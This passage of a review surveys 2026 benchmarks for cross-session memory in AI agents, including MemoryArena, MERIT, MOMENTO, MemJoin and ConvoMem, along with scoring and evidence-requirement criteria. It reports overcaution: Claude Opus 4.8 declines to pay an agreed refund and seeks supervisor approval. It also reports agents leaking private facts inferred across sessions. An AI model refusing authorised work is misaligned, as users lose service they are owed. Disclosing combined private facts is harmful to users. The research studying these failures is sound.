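*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 40 of the shopping tasks. On average, the models made 23.8% of purchases correctly without memory and 31.6% with Mem0, and completed at most 1.4% of bundles with any memory system. GPT-5.5 gained 16.5 points from Mem0, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nothing.

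However, these models wrote a single reply to each instruction instead of browsing the shop. *GAAMA* (2026) leaves out the shopping tasks because the prompt never shows the price or rating that decides each purchase. Without that information, a model that guessed among all five products would be right 20% of the time. A model that remembered enough to rule out the two incompatible products would be right a third of the time on each purchase after the first, or 31% overall. The measured scores are close to 20% and 31%. Mem0 may therefore have supplied most of what memory could contribute, and the remaining failures may be due to the missing prices and ratings.

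### Control runs for MemoryArena

MemoryArena's peer reviewers raised the same problem. One argued that the soundbar failure was a retrieval failure, so the benchmark might mainly measure how brittle standard search methods are. Another asked how the agent would do if it were given all the information it needed, and whether early mistakes were spoiling later subtasks. In their replies, He and colleagues argued that retrieval is part of memory, pointed out that agents with the full history also do badly, and reported two new experiments.

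In the first, He and colleagues inserted the correct results of earlier subtasks into memory, so that no agent had to build on its own mistakes. Scores rose by at most one percentage point for full-context reading, BM25 and a memory system called Mirix. The researchers conclude that accumulated mistakes are not the main cause of failure.

In the second, they gave an agent the correct earlier results, with short summaries of how to reach them in place of the long transcripts. This is the closest they came to an oracle setting. Success rose by 1.6 points in shopping, 5 in travel and 16 in mathematics. Since correct results alone had made almost no difference, most of the gain in mathematics probably came from the summaries. Shopping improved so little that most failures there must have other causes, such as the careless purchases described above.

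The result for search is unclear because He and colleagues reported an improvement of 54 points in their replies to the reviewers but 5 points in the published paper. The starting score was 6%, so a 54-point gain would mean that long or faulty histories cause most of the failures, while a 5-point gain would mean that the agent usually can't find the answer even with a good history. They also wrote in the replies that search benefited especially, which fits 54 better than 5.

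A reviewer also suggested running each task as one long session to measure how much splitting it up hurts performance. He et al. declined because a long prompt itself lowers performance. That is a fair objection to using the single-session run alone, but combining it with a run on short summaries could help separate the effect of length from the effect of lost information.

### MERIT: acting on an updated value

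*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) includes several such controls in its benchmark, MERIT. The benchmark's tasks involve customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in series of four to six sessions. In a typical series, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session they agree on a different amount. The customer then asks for the refund without naming a figure. The agent succeeds only if it pays the latest agreed amount during that session.

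Mishra and Mishra first ran GPT-4.1-mini without memory. It failed every task that depended on an earlier session, as expected, because an automated check had confirmed that the needed values appeared only in earlier sessions. It completed 83% to 100% of the other tasks, so it could use the tools. The researchers then gave it the transcripts of all earlier sessions. The table shows the percentage of updated-value tasks it completed with these transcripts and with three kinds of memory, averaged over three runs.

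| Memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier transcripts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Embedding search | 70 | 38 | 37 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 98 | 80 | 100 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 93 | 90 | 90 |

These controls make the low scores for embedding search much easier to interpret than those on MemoryArena. The model can use the tools and act on the latest value when it has the transcripts, so the low scores must come from what the search retrieves or how it presents the results.

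Even when the search finds the latest value, the agent may not use it. In an earlier run, embedding search retrieved the latest value in 55 sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them (55%). The search often returned the old and new values together, with nothing to indicate which was newer. The agent sometimes asked the user, sometimes used the old value and sometimes averaged the two. To recognise the current value, which appears in only one session, the agent has to know the order of the sessions.

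The 55% is probably a slight underestimate. Mishra and Mishra automatically checked whether the agent had acted on a value, and a human reviewer disagreed with the result in 7 of 100 cases. In all seven, the agent had used the value but the check had missed it, usually because the format had changed.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the clearest case of a model recalling a value but not acting on it. With all the transcripts in its prompt, it completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks with updated values. In the failures, it quoted the right amount but declined to pay. It noted that the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said, and it asked for a supervisor's approval, as a careful employee might. These tasks were scored as failures, although no memory system was involved and the model had forgotten nothing. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all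 of these tasks with the transcripts and 75% with embedding search, so its lower score with embedding search did come from memory.

### Momento: treating old sessions as current

Other agents may rely too heavily on memory, unlike Opus 4.8, which was cautious about using it. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 161 tasks on a simulated restaurant platform. Returning customers book tables, order food and manage their memberships, and the agent has 26 tools for looking up information and making changes. At each turn, it also receives short summaries of relevant past sessions.

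To succeed, the agent must leave the platform's database in the right state, give the customer the right information and make the expected tool calls in order. Merin and colleagues ran each task three times with each of five models. Gemma 4 31B did best, succeeding at least once on 78.3% of tasks but all three times on only 47.8%. The figures for GPT-5.4-mini were 75.2% and 44.7%. These scores are far higher than MemoryArena's, but a user would notice how often the same request succeeds once and then fails.

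Most failures occurred because agents skipped tool calls, mainly those for checking information such as a customer's current membership benefits. Merin and colleagues infer that the agents assumed information from old sessions was still current. The prompt included a warning that summaries might be out of date and an instruction to check anything that could have changed.

This explanation is plausible, but it is unclear from a missing call alone whether the agent relied on an old summary or judged the check unnecessary for the request. The scoring treats both as failures, even if the agent makes the right booking and tells the customer the right thing. Running the same tasks without the summaries would help distinguish the two causes. If the agents then made the missing checks, the old sessions would be the likely cause. If they still skipped them, the problem would lie in how they use tools.

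## MemJoin: combining facts that the user never meant to be combined

So far, combining facts from different sessions has counted as a success, but an agent that can connect a conference in Lisbon to a sister in Lisbon can also connect facts that the user would rather keep apart. Each fact may be harmless in the session where the user mentioned it, but the agent may reveal what the facts imply together while writing a routine message to someone else. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, call this cross-session inference. Their benchmark, MemJoin, tests for it with 288 synthetic cases.

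### A message about a payment date

One case has four short sessions:

1. The first explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment schedule for rent arrears at Amberlow Walk Neighbourhood Centre.
2. The second links the user's next payment date to a "post-renewal sequence".
3. The third connects that sequence to Wickerway Circuit.
4. The fourth gives the date, 23 October 2029.

The user later asks the agent to write to a letting desk about changing the payment date. The desk doesn't need to know about the arrears, but an agent that has combined the facts from earlier sessions could write that the user has a rent arrears repayment at Amberlow Walk on 23 October.

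A filter that checks each session as it arrives would have little basis for blocking any of them. The first session explains a name without linking it to the user, and the fourth contains only a date. The agent can't yet predict which later session will connect them.

Yang and colleagues print only one real answer to this request. It comes from Qwen3.5-9B with A-Mem, and it keeps to the task. The answer beside it, which does disclose information, is a made-up example.

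### Cases and controls

Yang and colleagues started each case with a secret that links a person to a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date. They spread clues to the secret over four or five sessions, each with one user message and a brief acknowledgement. The cases cover 12 kinds of personal information, including medical, financial and immigration details. In half of them, the recipient has a legitimate role but doesn't need the secret. In the other half, sharing it would suit neither the recipient nor the purpose.

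Three language models checked every case. All three had to find that no single session linked the person to the service, and at least two had to recover the whole secret from the full history. None could still recover it after the researchers broke one of the connecting references.

The six memory systems were A-Mem, LangMem, Mem0, MemGPT (the predecessor of Letta), MemoryBank and SimpleMem. Each processed the sessions in order and returned at most five items for the later request. In the main test, Qwen3.5-9B wrote every answer with thinking turned off. Its prompt included an instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't require.

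The same model also answered with everything each system had stored, with the original sessions, and with no history. The test with the original sessions shows how often the model discloses the secret when no memory system has lost any information. With no history, the model never disclosed the secret, so the secrets can't be guessed from the requests.

Three LLM judges graded how much of the secret each answer contained. An answer counts as a disclosure only if it links the user to the service and states both the place and the date, and a case counts only if at least two of its three trials produce a disclosure. Under this strict definition, a message telling the letting desk that the user is in arrears would not count unless it also named the centre and the date, although the arrears are probably what the user most wants to hide. The headline rates therefore understate how much leaks. Of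 MemGPT's 864 answers, 93 were full disclosures and another 131 contained part of the protected facts, not always linked to the user.

### Forgetting that looks like discretion

To trace what happened to the clues, Yang and colleagues searched for the service, place and date in each system's stored records and again in the text given to the model. If one of them is missing from the records, the system lost it during storage. If the records contain all three but the text given to the model doesn't, retrieval missed at least one. If all three reached the model and the answer doesn't disclose the secret, the model either failed to combine them or combined them without stating the result.

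The table gives percentages for Qwen3.5-9B in 2026. The last column covers only trials in which the model received all three details, either through retrieval or, in the full-history row, through the original sessions.

| Memory system | All three details stored | All three reached the model | Cases disclosed, retrieved items | Cases disclosed, everything stored | Answers disclosing when all three arrived |
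|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 100.0 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 14.4 |
| MemGPT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| Mem0 | 99.7 | 64.8 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| SimpleMem | 100.0 | 81.5 | 9.4 | 17.7 | 11.8 |
| MemoryBank | 99.8 | 98.4 | 8.7 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| LangMem | 60.2 | 60.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 13.8 |
| Full history | – | 100.0 | 22.9 | – | 22.9 |
| No history | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

LangMem has the lowest disclosure rate, less than half of A-Mem's, but in about 40% of trials it had failed to store at least one of the three details. When all three reached the model, it disclosed the secret about as often as with A-Mem. Mem0 stored the details almost every time but often failed to retrieve them, and giving the model everything Mem0 had stored raised disclosure from 9.4% to 14.6%. Yang and colleagues warn that a low rate may simply mean that the system lost the information. The last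 column doesn't fully correct for this, since the trials that pass the check differ between systems.

A-Mem and MemGPT delivered all three details every time, yet they led to far fewer disclosed secrets than the full history did, possibly because the check tests only for the details, not the links between them. A record could keep the arrears schedule, the centre and the date but lose the sentence that ties the user's payment to Wickerway Circuit.

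In a further experiment, the model disclosed less when the same sensitive details were harder to connect to the user. Yang and colleagues replaced names and identifiers shared between records with a different label in each place. Across 207 cases in which all three details remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, and from 25.6% to 8.7% with the original messages presented as separate records.

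The protocol can't distinguish a model that misses the connection from one that makes it but doesn't reveal it, because both write the same harmless message. Giving the model the same records and asking directly what the October payment was for would help tell them apart. A small model that answers without reasoning first probably misses many of these connections, so poor reasoning likely explains some of its apparent restraint.

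The histories are also very short, at four or five sessions each, so a system that retrieves up to five items can return nearly everything. In a history of several hundred sessions, the clues to any one secret would be less likely to be retrieved together, but there would also be many more secrets to infer.

### What changes the disclosure rate

How often the model disclosed secrets depended on how the clues were arranged. With the full history, it disclosed 27 to 29 of 96 secrets in each of the two groups with four sessions, but 10 of 96 in the group where a fifth session revised or linked earlier facts. Memory can also make some secrets more likely to be disclosed. With A-Mem, the model disclosed 15 secrets that it had not disclosed when it read the original sessions, perhaps because A-Mem's notes made the connections easier to see.

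Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of 3 to 31 billion parameters, five of them with thinking both on and off. Disclosure from retrieved items ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%, and every memory system leaked some secrets with every model. Thinking had mixed effects. When the models were given everything A-Mem had stored, thinking cut Qwen3.5-9B's disclosure from 14.9% to 5.2% but raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 14.9% to 17.4%. Thinking may help a model both work out a secret and recognise that it shouldn't be shared.

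Rates can be much higher when the clues arrive during a single task. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models results from several tools, such as a calendar and a bank statement, that revealed a sensitive conclusion only when combined. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion needed two results to 93.4% when it needed five, whereas one would expect it to fall if longer combinations were simply harder.

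Several differences could explain why MemJoin's rates are so much lower than those in the tool tasks. In the tool tasks, every result that contained a clue also contained something the task required, so the model had to work through all of them. The judges also counted an answer as a leak if it clearly implied the conclusion, and the standard prompt did not ask for restraint. But telling the models to include only what the task needed helped little. Across four models, it lowered leakage from 89.4% to 87.1% without thinking and from 81.4% to 69.8% with thinking.

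MemJoin's figures may understate how much repeated use exposes, because in its main test the model always chooses the most likely next word. With the full history, this produced 198 disclosing answers from 66 disclosed cases, exactly three per case. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) instead sampled varied answers from GPT-5, which received a list of personal facts and had to write messages to people such as landlords and employers. GPT-5 revealed 9.6% of the facts to someone who shouldn't have received them when it answered each request once, and 25.1% when it answered each request five times.

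### Preventing disclosure

Yang and colleagues tried five remedies. The table shows the percentages of secrets disclosed and tasks completed when Qwen3.5-9B used retrieved items. The results without a remedy vary by a tenth of a percentage point between comparisons because a few cases lack complete grades.

| Remedy | A-Mem, disclosed | A-Mem, completed | MemGPT, disclosed | MemGPT, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
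| None | 13.9 | 20.1 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2 | 20.2 | 5.9 | 20.9 |
| Masking personal details | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Removing links between records | 5.6 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing on only one record | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.3 | 28.1 |

Masking details and passing on only one record prevent disclosure by making the agent forget. Removing links looks better in the table, but it leads to more refusals, which the overall completion rate doesn't show. On the 204 tasks where the answer only has to contain certain content, the share of full or partial refusals rose from 10.1% to 19.8% with A-Mem and from 13.6% to 24.5% with MemGPT. The user's own requests seem to depend on some of the links that were removed.

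Nearly all of the apparent improvement from filtering comes from the 84 tasks that count as complete only if the answer leaves out unrelated personal details. On the other 204 tasks, the content tasks, average completion across the six systems fell from 13.6% to 12.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter was GPT-5.6 Terra, and the researchers told it which kinds of information each recipient could and could not receive, which an everyday assistant would have to work out for itself. The same model was one of the three judges, so it helped to grade its own edits.

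Training the answering model has drawbacks too. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained to share only what suits the context. With A-Mem, a privacy-focused reasoning prompt alone reduced the original model's disclosure from 6.9% to 2.1% without hurting its performance on the content tasks. The trained version reduced disclosure further, to 1.0%, but completed only 5.9% of those tasks, compared with 11.3% for the original model with the same prompt.

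### Is there a trade-off?

Among the six systems, A-Mem completed the most tasks and disclosed the most secrets, while LangMem completed the fewest and disclosed the fewest. Even so, MemJoin doesn't test whether an agent has to risk unwanted combinations to make useful ones, because its tasks don't require the agent to combine the clues. The model completed 12.8% of them with no history and only 18.1% with all of it. Across the six systems, 11% of the answers that disclosed the secret completed the task, compared with 18% of the others, although the 84 tasks that penalise unrelated details account for some of this difference.

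A proper test would use the same history for two requests. The user could first ask privately which repayment is due on 23 October, which requires the whole chain of facts, and then ask the agent to write the message to the letting desk. A good agent would answer the question and leave the arrears out of the message. An agent that failed to answer the question and also left out the arrears would get a perfect privacy score despite having a memory problem.

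Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested both kinds of combination in a different setting. They divided information among several agents, none of which had enough to answer alone, and had another agent question them in turn. Some of the 119 scenarios led to a sensitive conclusion and others to a harmless one. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B blocked only 31.1% of the sensitive queries. It blocked 88.8% when each agent was told to consider what the questioner might be trying to learn. But across the three models tested, this defence reduced success on harmless combinations from 65–76% with simpler prompts to 53–62%. The trade-off was smaller when the agents pooled what they had been asked and voted on each query, which blocked 86–90% of sensitive queries and kept success on harmless ones at 66–70%.

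Better memory doesn't always mean worse privacy when the facts need no combining. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) ran the same memory systems on LongMemEval and on a test of sharing stored personal facts. Their own system, MilaMem, had the best LongMemEval score, 73.2%, and leaked something private in 57.6% of the sharing tasks. A baseline that kept only the most recent material scored 51.0% on LongMemEval and leaked in 69.0% of the sharing tasks.

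Goel and colleagues also report the share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks, so an agent gains nothing by forgetting what the user needs. MilaMem gave such answers on 30.9% of tasks, slightly less than the 33.2% for an agent with no memory. Adding a check that withheld sensitive memories unless the task clearly needed them raised MilaMem's share to 46.0%, while its share of helpful answers fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%.

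MemJoin also fixes the sessions in advance, so the agent's replies can't affect what the user reveals next. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users over 80 sessions each and measured how many personal attributes a model could infer from the accumulated record. Agents that consulted their memory gave better answers, but by the later sessions their records revealed more about the users. The agents tended to mention or assume things from earlier sessions, and users confirmed them or let them pass, which turned hints into recorded facts. Telling the agent not to state or assume personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in the answers.

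## How the benchmarks ensure that several sessions are needed

A model may be able to answer a question labelled "multi-session" from a single session, from what it already knows or by guessing. A correct answer is then weak evidence that the model combined facts from several sessions. Yang and colleagues checked MemJoin's secrets by breaking a link between sessions and confirming that models could no longer recover the answer, but few other developers check their questions this way.

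### A strict criterion

Suppose a question q has the reference answer a and a set of evidence sessions E = {e₁, …, eₙ}, with n at least two. Let M(q, X) be the answer a capable model gives when it can read only the sessions in X. The question strictly needs all n sessions if

- M(q, E) = a, so the model is right when it has all the evidence sessions
- M(q, E without eᵢ) ≠ a for every i, so it is wrong whichever one is missing
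- M(q, ∅) ≠ a, so it is wrong with no sessions at all

The third condition catches answers that come from general knowledge or from the question's wording. It looks redundant, since a model that fails with one session missing should also fail with no sessions, but testing it takes one run per question instead of n. Many developers test only this condition.

The second condition is harder to test. A model that knows only one of two hotel prices can still guess correctly which was higher, so the tester needs repeated runs. Other sessions may also repeat a needed fact. In the plant example, the monstera from April came up again in May. If the test used only the listed evidence, the April session would seem necessary, but in the full history the May session could replace it.

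Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *Convomem Benchmark*, come closest to testing all three parts. Their benchmark, ConvoMem, has 75,336 questions about a simulated user's conversations. They kept a question only if small models such as GPT-4o-mini answered it correctly at least twice in a row when given the evidence conversations, and failed without them. For questions with several evidence conversations, they also removed each conversation in turn and rejected the question if a model could still answer it. Fewer than 5% of generated examples passed every check.

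The table compares ConvoMem with the benchmarks from earlier sections and with APM-Bench, which tests memory for first-person video. *Persistent Memory for Real-World Egocentric Streaming Video Assistants* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents APM-Bench. A dash means no known test of that part.

| Benchmark | All evidence given | Part of it removed | No history given | Evidence sessions | History |
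|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoMem | Right twice in a row | Each conversation in turn | Must fail | 1–6 | 2–300 conversations |
| MemJoin | Two of three models recover the secret | One link broken | No disclosures | 4–5 | 4–5 sessions |
| UTILMEM | Sets the reference answer | Random sessions, two rounds | – | Median 3–6 | 120,000 tokens |
| MEMLENS | 90–100% correct | Photos only | – | 3–8 | 32,000–256,000 tokens |
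| SubtleMemory (world facts) | 95% correct | – | 1% correct | About 2 | 212,000 tokens |
| MERIT (updated values) | 100% completed | – | None completed | 1, plus the order | 4–6 sessions |
| MEME (Cascade) | 74% correct | – | Invented names | 2 or more | 35,000 tokens |
| RECON | 35–36% correct | – | Guessable questions dropped | Entries in one file | 50,000–100,000 tokens |
| APM-Bench | Scores rise 20–31 points | – | Guessable questions dropped | 1–5 | 69 minutes of video |
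| MemoryArena | Little gain in shopping or travel | – | 11% of tasks solved | Varies | About 7 sessions |
| LongMemEval-S | 87% correct (GPT-4o) | – | – | 1.9 on average | 115,000 tokens |
| LoCoMo | – | – | 5% correct | Mostly 1 | 17,000 tokens |
| BEAM | – | – | – | Several passages | 100,000–10 million tokens |

Even in ConvoMem, only a fifth of the questions have to pass the full test. Pakhomov and colleagues say that about 60% of their questions spread the evidence over several messages, each in its own conversation, but by their own counts the figure is 38,476, or 51%. Of these, 18,323 concern facts that changed, such as a meeting moved from Tuesday to Friday, for which the check requires only that the last update be necessary. Another 4,910 have no answer in the history. That leaves 15,243 questions, such as how many shares a user owns after buying 50, later buying 30 more and then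 selling 20. Since the validating models were small, a stronger model might still infer some of the answers from partial evidence.

### HotpotQA and MuSiQue

Researchers working on multi-hop question answering, in which a model must combine facts from several documents, faced the same problem years earlier. HotpotQA, a dataset from 2018, gives a model ten Wikipedia paragraphs. People wrote each question to require facts from two of them, and the other eight are distractors.

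Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine them. It scored 67 F1, while the best published systems scored about 70. On 200 questions, people scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and still scored 82 without one of the two needed paragraphs.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo and from another that it used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the former name without first learning which animal the reserve protects.

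Min and colleagues examined 100 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph names the thing to look up in the other. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example, and in 26 the question contained more clues than a reader needed. Bridge questions make up about 80% of HotpotQA, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). The rest are comparisons, of which 45% clearly need both paragraphs and another 36% may. If the samples are typical, only 31% to 38% of the dataset's questions require combining paragraphs.

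An agent can take the same shortcut with chained facts in chat histories. If the sister in Lisbon is the only relative the user has mentioned, the agent can suggest staying with her without finding out where the conference is. To prevent this, the history needs to include relatives in other cities.

Harder distractors only partly solve the problem. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that led their single-paragraph model to wrong answers, its score fell from 67 to 47, but training the model on such distractors raised it back to 60.

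Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built the need for several steps into the questions. They started from simple questions and joined two whenever the answer to the first appeared in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" They then tested the parts with a strong model M. If C is the set of paragraphs, and step qᵢ with answer aᵢ uses the answer to an earlier step qⱼ, the question should satisfy

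- M(qᵢ with the answer to qⱼ blanked out, C) ≠ aᵢ
- M(qᵢ, no paragraphs) ≠ aᵢ

The model must therefore be unable to find the successor from "Who succeeded ___?" alone. Only 26.5% of the candidate second steps passed.

Trivedi and colleagues use a short calculation to show why shortcuts matter. If a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, it completes the chain with probability pᵏ. If it can also skip to the last step and succeed with probability r, following the chain is more likely to succeed only when r < pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and four steps, the shortcut must work less than about 66% of the time.

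A model limited to one paragraph scored 65 F1 on HotpotQA and 32 on MuSiQue. Without the blanking filter, it scored 59 on MuSiQue and a model that read every paragraph scored 61, so reading the other paragraphs added only 2 points. With the filter, the scores fell to 32 and 42, and the difference grew to 10 points.

Trivedi and colleagues also paired each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack one of the needed facts. A model earns credit only if it recognises which version it can answer. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 36 to 2, while the best full model's fell from 52 to 35. MEME similarly asks each question before and after a change. A cross-session benchmark could create an unanswerable copy of each question by deleting one evidence session, then check that the agent says it lacks the information.

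### What labels and averages hide

"Cross-session" has more than one meaning. In APM-Bench it means that the evidence comes from before the current session. Huang and colleagues report that, of the 1,249 questions and tasks that rely on earlier sessions, 987 have all their decisive evidence in one session, 186 need two sessions, 65 need three, and 11 need four or five.

The "Cross-session Understanding" category has 887 questions, of which 220 have evidence in more than one earlier session. Most of those 220 ask about the order of events or changes over time. A system that answered every single-session question correctly and failed all the others would score 75%, higher than the best reported score of 69%. The category score therefore can't be used to tell whether a system combines facts from several sessions. A question that needs several pieces of evidence doesn't always need several sessions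 either, because a third of the questions about order and change have all their evidence in one session.

APM-Bench also includes 362 tasks in which the assistant must connect an earlier session with what the camera shows now, such as giving a reminder that the user requested the day before. These tasks combine sessions if the current one counts, but 320 of them require recalling only one earlier session.

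An average can also hide questions that need only one session. *ActMem* (2026) reports an average of 1.90 evidence sessions per LongMemEval question, but some questions need one session and others list as many as six. *OmniMemBench* (2026), a benchmark with text, images, audio and video, averages 3.39 evidence sessions per question in histories of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. Both averages count every session on the evidence lists, which may include some that a model doesn't need.

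*M³Exam* (2026) reports that 42% of its 1,510 cross-session questions span five or more sessions, and some span 17. The span measures how far apart the evidence lies, so a question that spans 17 sessions might need only the first and the last.

### The full-context objection

A question that needs facts from several sessions doesn't need a memory system if the whole history fits in the prompt. Pakhomov and colleagues argue that it normally does early on, because a user's history starts empty and grows slowly. They estimate that an hour of conversation a day produces about 100,000 tokens in four weeks.

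In tests on histories of up to 150 conversations, Gemini 2.5 models given the full history answered 70–82% of the harder questions correctly, while Mem0 answered 30–45%. Mem0's 30–45% comes from questions about preferences and unstated connections, such as remembering a user's broken ankle when suggesting weekend plans. On questions about plainly stated facts, Mem0 trailed the full-history models by 15 to 25 points.

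The advantage of full-context reading was largest when the evidence was spread across several messages. With 300 conversations, full-context reading had an accuracy on stated facts of about 84% when the answer needed one message and 83% when it needed six. Mem0's accuracy fell from 61% with one message to 38% with three and 25% with six. These drops are smaller than they would be if Mem0 found each fact independently 61% of the time, in which case it would find all three facts in 23% of cases and all six in 5%. Perhaps this is because facts about the same subject tend to be retrieved together.

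Pakhomov and colleagues also tried having the model read the history in blocks of ten conversations, extract what seemed relevant from each block, and answer from the extracts. On unstated connections, this scored 71% against 64% for full-context reading when there was one evidence message, but 58% against 66% when there were two. This is probably because a fact may look irrelevant when the model reads it without the other, which is also the risk with Kfir and Kfir's separate readings.

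One reply to the objection is that full-context reading is expensive and slow. At 300 conversations, it cost up to 95 times as much per answer as Mem0 and took 23 seconds instead of three to seven. Pakhomov and colleagues recommend it for about the first 30 conversations, consider it workable but expensive up to 150, and expect most developers to switch to retrieval beyond 300.

Building a memory also uses tokens. On LongMemEval-S, Deng and colleagues list 105,000 tokens per question for full-context reading. Their own system uses about 17,000 per question, after spending 421,000 to process the history. Its total falls below that of full-context reading at the fifth question about the same history. With discounts for reusing a cached prompt, it would take more questions to save money.

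Whether full-context reading is also less accurate depends on the model. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on LongMemEval-S. They scored 0.11 to 0.19 with the full history and 0.54 to 0.67 with the best memory method. Yet Yadav's Qwen 3.8 27B, a model of similar size, answered 92.8% of the questions from the full history. Compression can also be accurate. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites 94.87% for Mastra, which keeps a compressed log of the whole history in the prompt and retrieves nothing, and reports 93.0% for its own retrieval system.

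The length of the history is a more lasting obstacle to reading every session in one prompt. At Pakhomov and colleagues' rate, a daily user would fill a million-token prompt in about nine months and reach the length of LongMemEval-M in about 14. Agents that carry out tasks can reach these lengths sooner. Huang, Zhang and colleagues left out full-context reading on their two agent benchmarks because the accumulated history exceeded every context window they tested.

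Video reaches the limit even sooner. In APM-Bench, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 69% of the cross-session questions correctly when it replayed the earlier videos and 48% when it had only text summaries of them. But the replay used at most 1,024 frames, which cover 17 minutes at one frame per second, while the average series of sessions lasts 69 minutes. The model also took 46 seconds to respond with replay and 15 seconds with summaries.

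Because of this objection, results on short histories are weaker evidence about memory systems. Much of the published evidence is of this kind, since LoCoMo and LongMemEval account for 62% of the benchmark results in Huang, Zhang and colleagues' survey of 52 systems.

### Synthetic and human-written data

Most of these histories are synthetic because the strict criterion is much easier to test when the developer has chosen which sessions contain each fact. In a real history, the developer would have to find every session that mentions a purchase before removing any of them.

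Pakhomov and colleagues point out, however, that LongMemEval takes filler conversations from other collections, so a system might recognise the generated evidence sessions by their style. That would make it easier to find several evidence sessions together and would raise cross-session scores in particular. The objection applies to only about half of LongMemEval's filler, since Wu and colleagues simulated the rest. ConvoMem generates its filler and evidence conversations by the same method.

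Synthetic facts also tend to appear only once, whereas people repeat themselves. Repetition makes a fact easier for an agent to find, but it makes counting harder because the agent must recognise duplicates. A benchmark without repetition may therefore understate how accurately agents chain facts together and overstate how accurately they compute totals.

Having people write or check the questions does not ensure that each one needs several sessions. People wrote HotpotQA's questions to require two paragraphs, but most need only one. APM-Bench uses recordings of real activities, with questions written by models and checked by people. Two annotators agreed closely on a sample of 300 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.868, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, they reviewed matters such as whether the evidence supported the answer, and a question that needs only one session can pass that review.

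### Exact scoring and LLM judges

Counting and summing questions are well suited to exact scoring, but a total can be correct because two mistakes cancel out. An agent that misses the monstera but counts the fig tree that the user never bought still gets six plants. Asking it to list the purchases as well would expose both errors.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score exactly, but a model can get some right by guessing. APM-Bench's cross-session questions have four options, and a model that saw only the four most recent frames scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from chance. If Gemini 3.6 Flash guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, its score of 69% would mean it knew about 59% of the answers.

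Another option is to score the retrieved evidence. *HeadMem* (2026) does this on LongMemEval-S, counting an evidence turn as found if the system selected at least half of the turn's tokens. This needs no judge, but it gives partial credit for partial evidence and doesn't measure whether the model combined the evidence it received.

Lists and longer answers usually need an LLM judge, and the judge's rules can change cross-session scores more than single-session ones. This is because an answer about one fact is usually right or wrong, but one that draws on six sessions can be partly right. If five of its six parts are correct, LongMemEval's judge rejects the answer, while BEAM's gives it most of the credit. Letting the judge consult the conversation raised MemStrata's LoCoMo score four times as much on multi-hop questions as on single-hop ones.

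Small samples add further uncertainty. A score of 88% on LongMemEval's 133 multi-session questions has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. ConvoMem's larger sample reduces this error, but not the errors caused by a judge that accepts incomplete answers.

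## Where the answer is lost: storing, retrieval or answering

An agent that gives the wrong number of plants may have failed to store one of the purchases, failed to retrieve it, or had every purchase in its prompt and miscounted. Each failure needs a different fix, so several developers have sorted their systems' wrong answers by stage. Their results seem to conflict. *ETAMem* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60.4% of its system's errors on LoCoMo involved missing or incomplete evidence. *Chain-of-Memory* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 74.6% of errors on LongMemEval to reasoning.

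The table lists these figures with two other error counts from 2026. One comes from Deng and colleagues, who built a system called MERA, and the other from *LazyMem*, a system that compresses retrieved messages before the answering model reads them. The answering models were GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3 models with about 30 billion parameters. The last three columns are percentages of all wrong answers, across all question types.

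| System | Benchmark | Wrong answers | Evidence missing or incomplete | Wrong despite the evidence | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETAMem | LoCoMo | 236 | 60 | 40 | – |
| MERA | LoCoMo | 655 | 27 | 64 | 9 |
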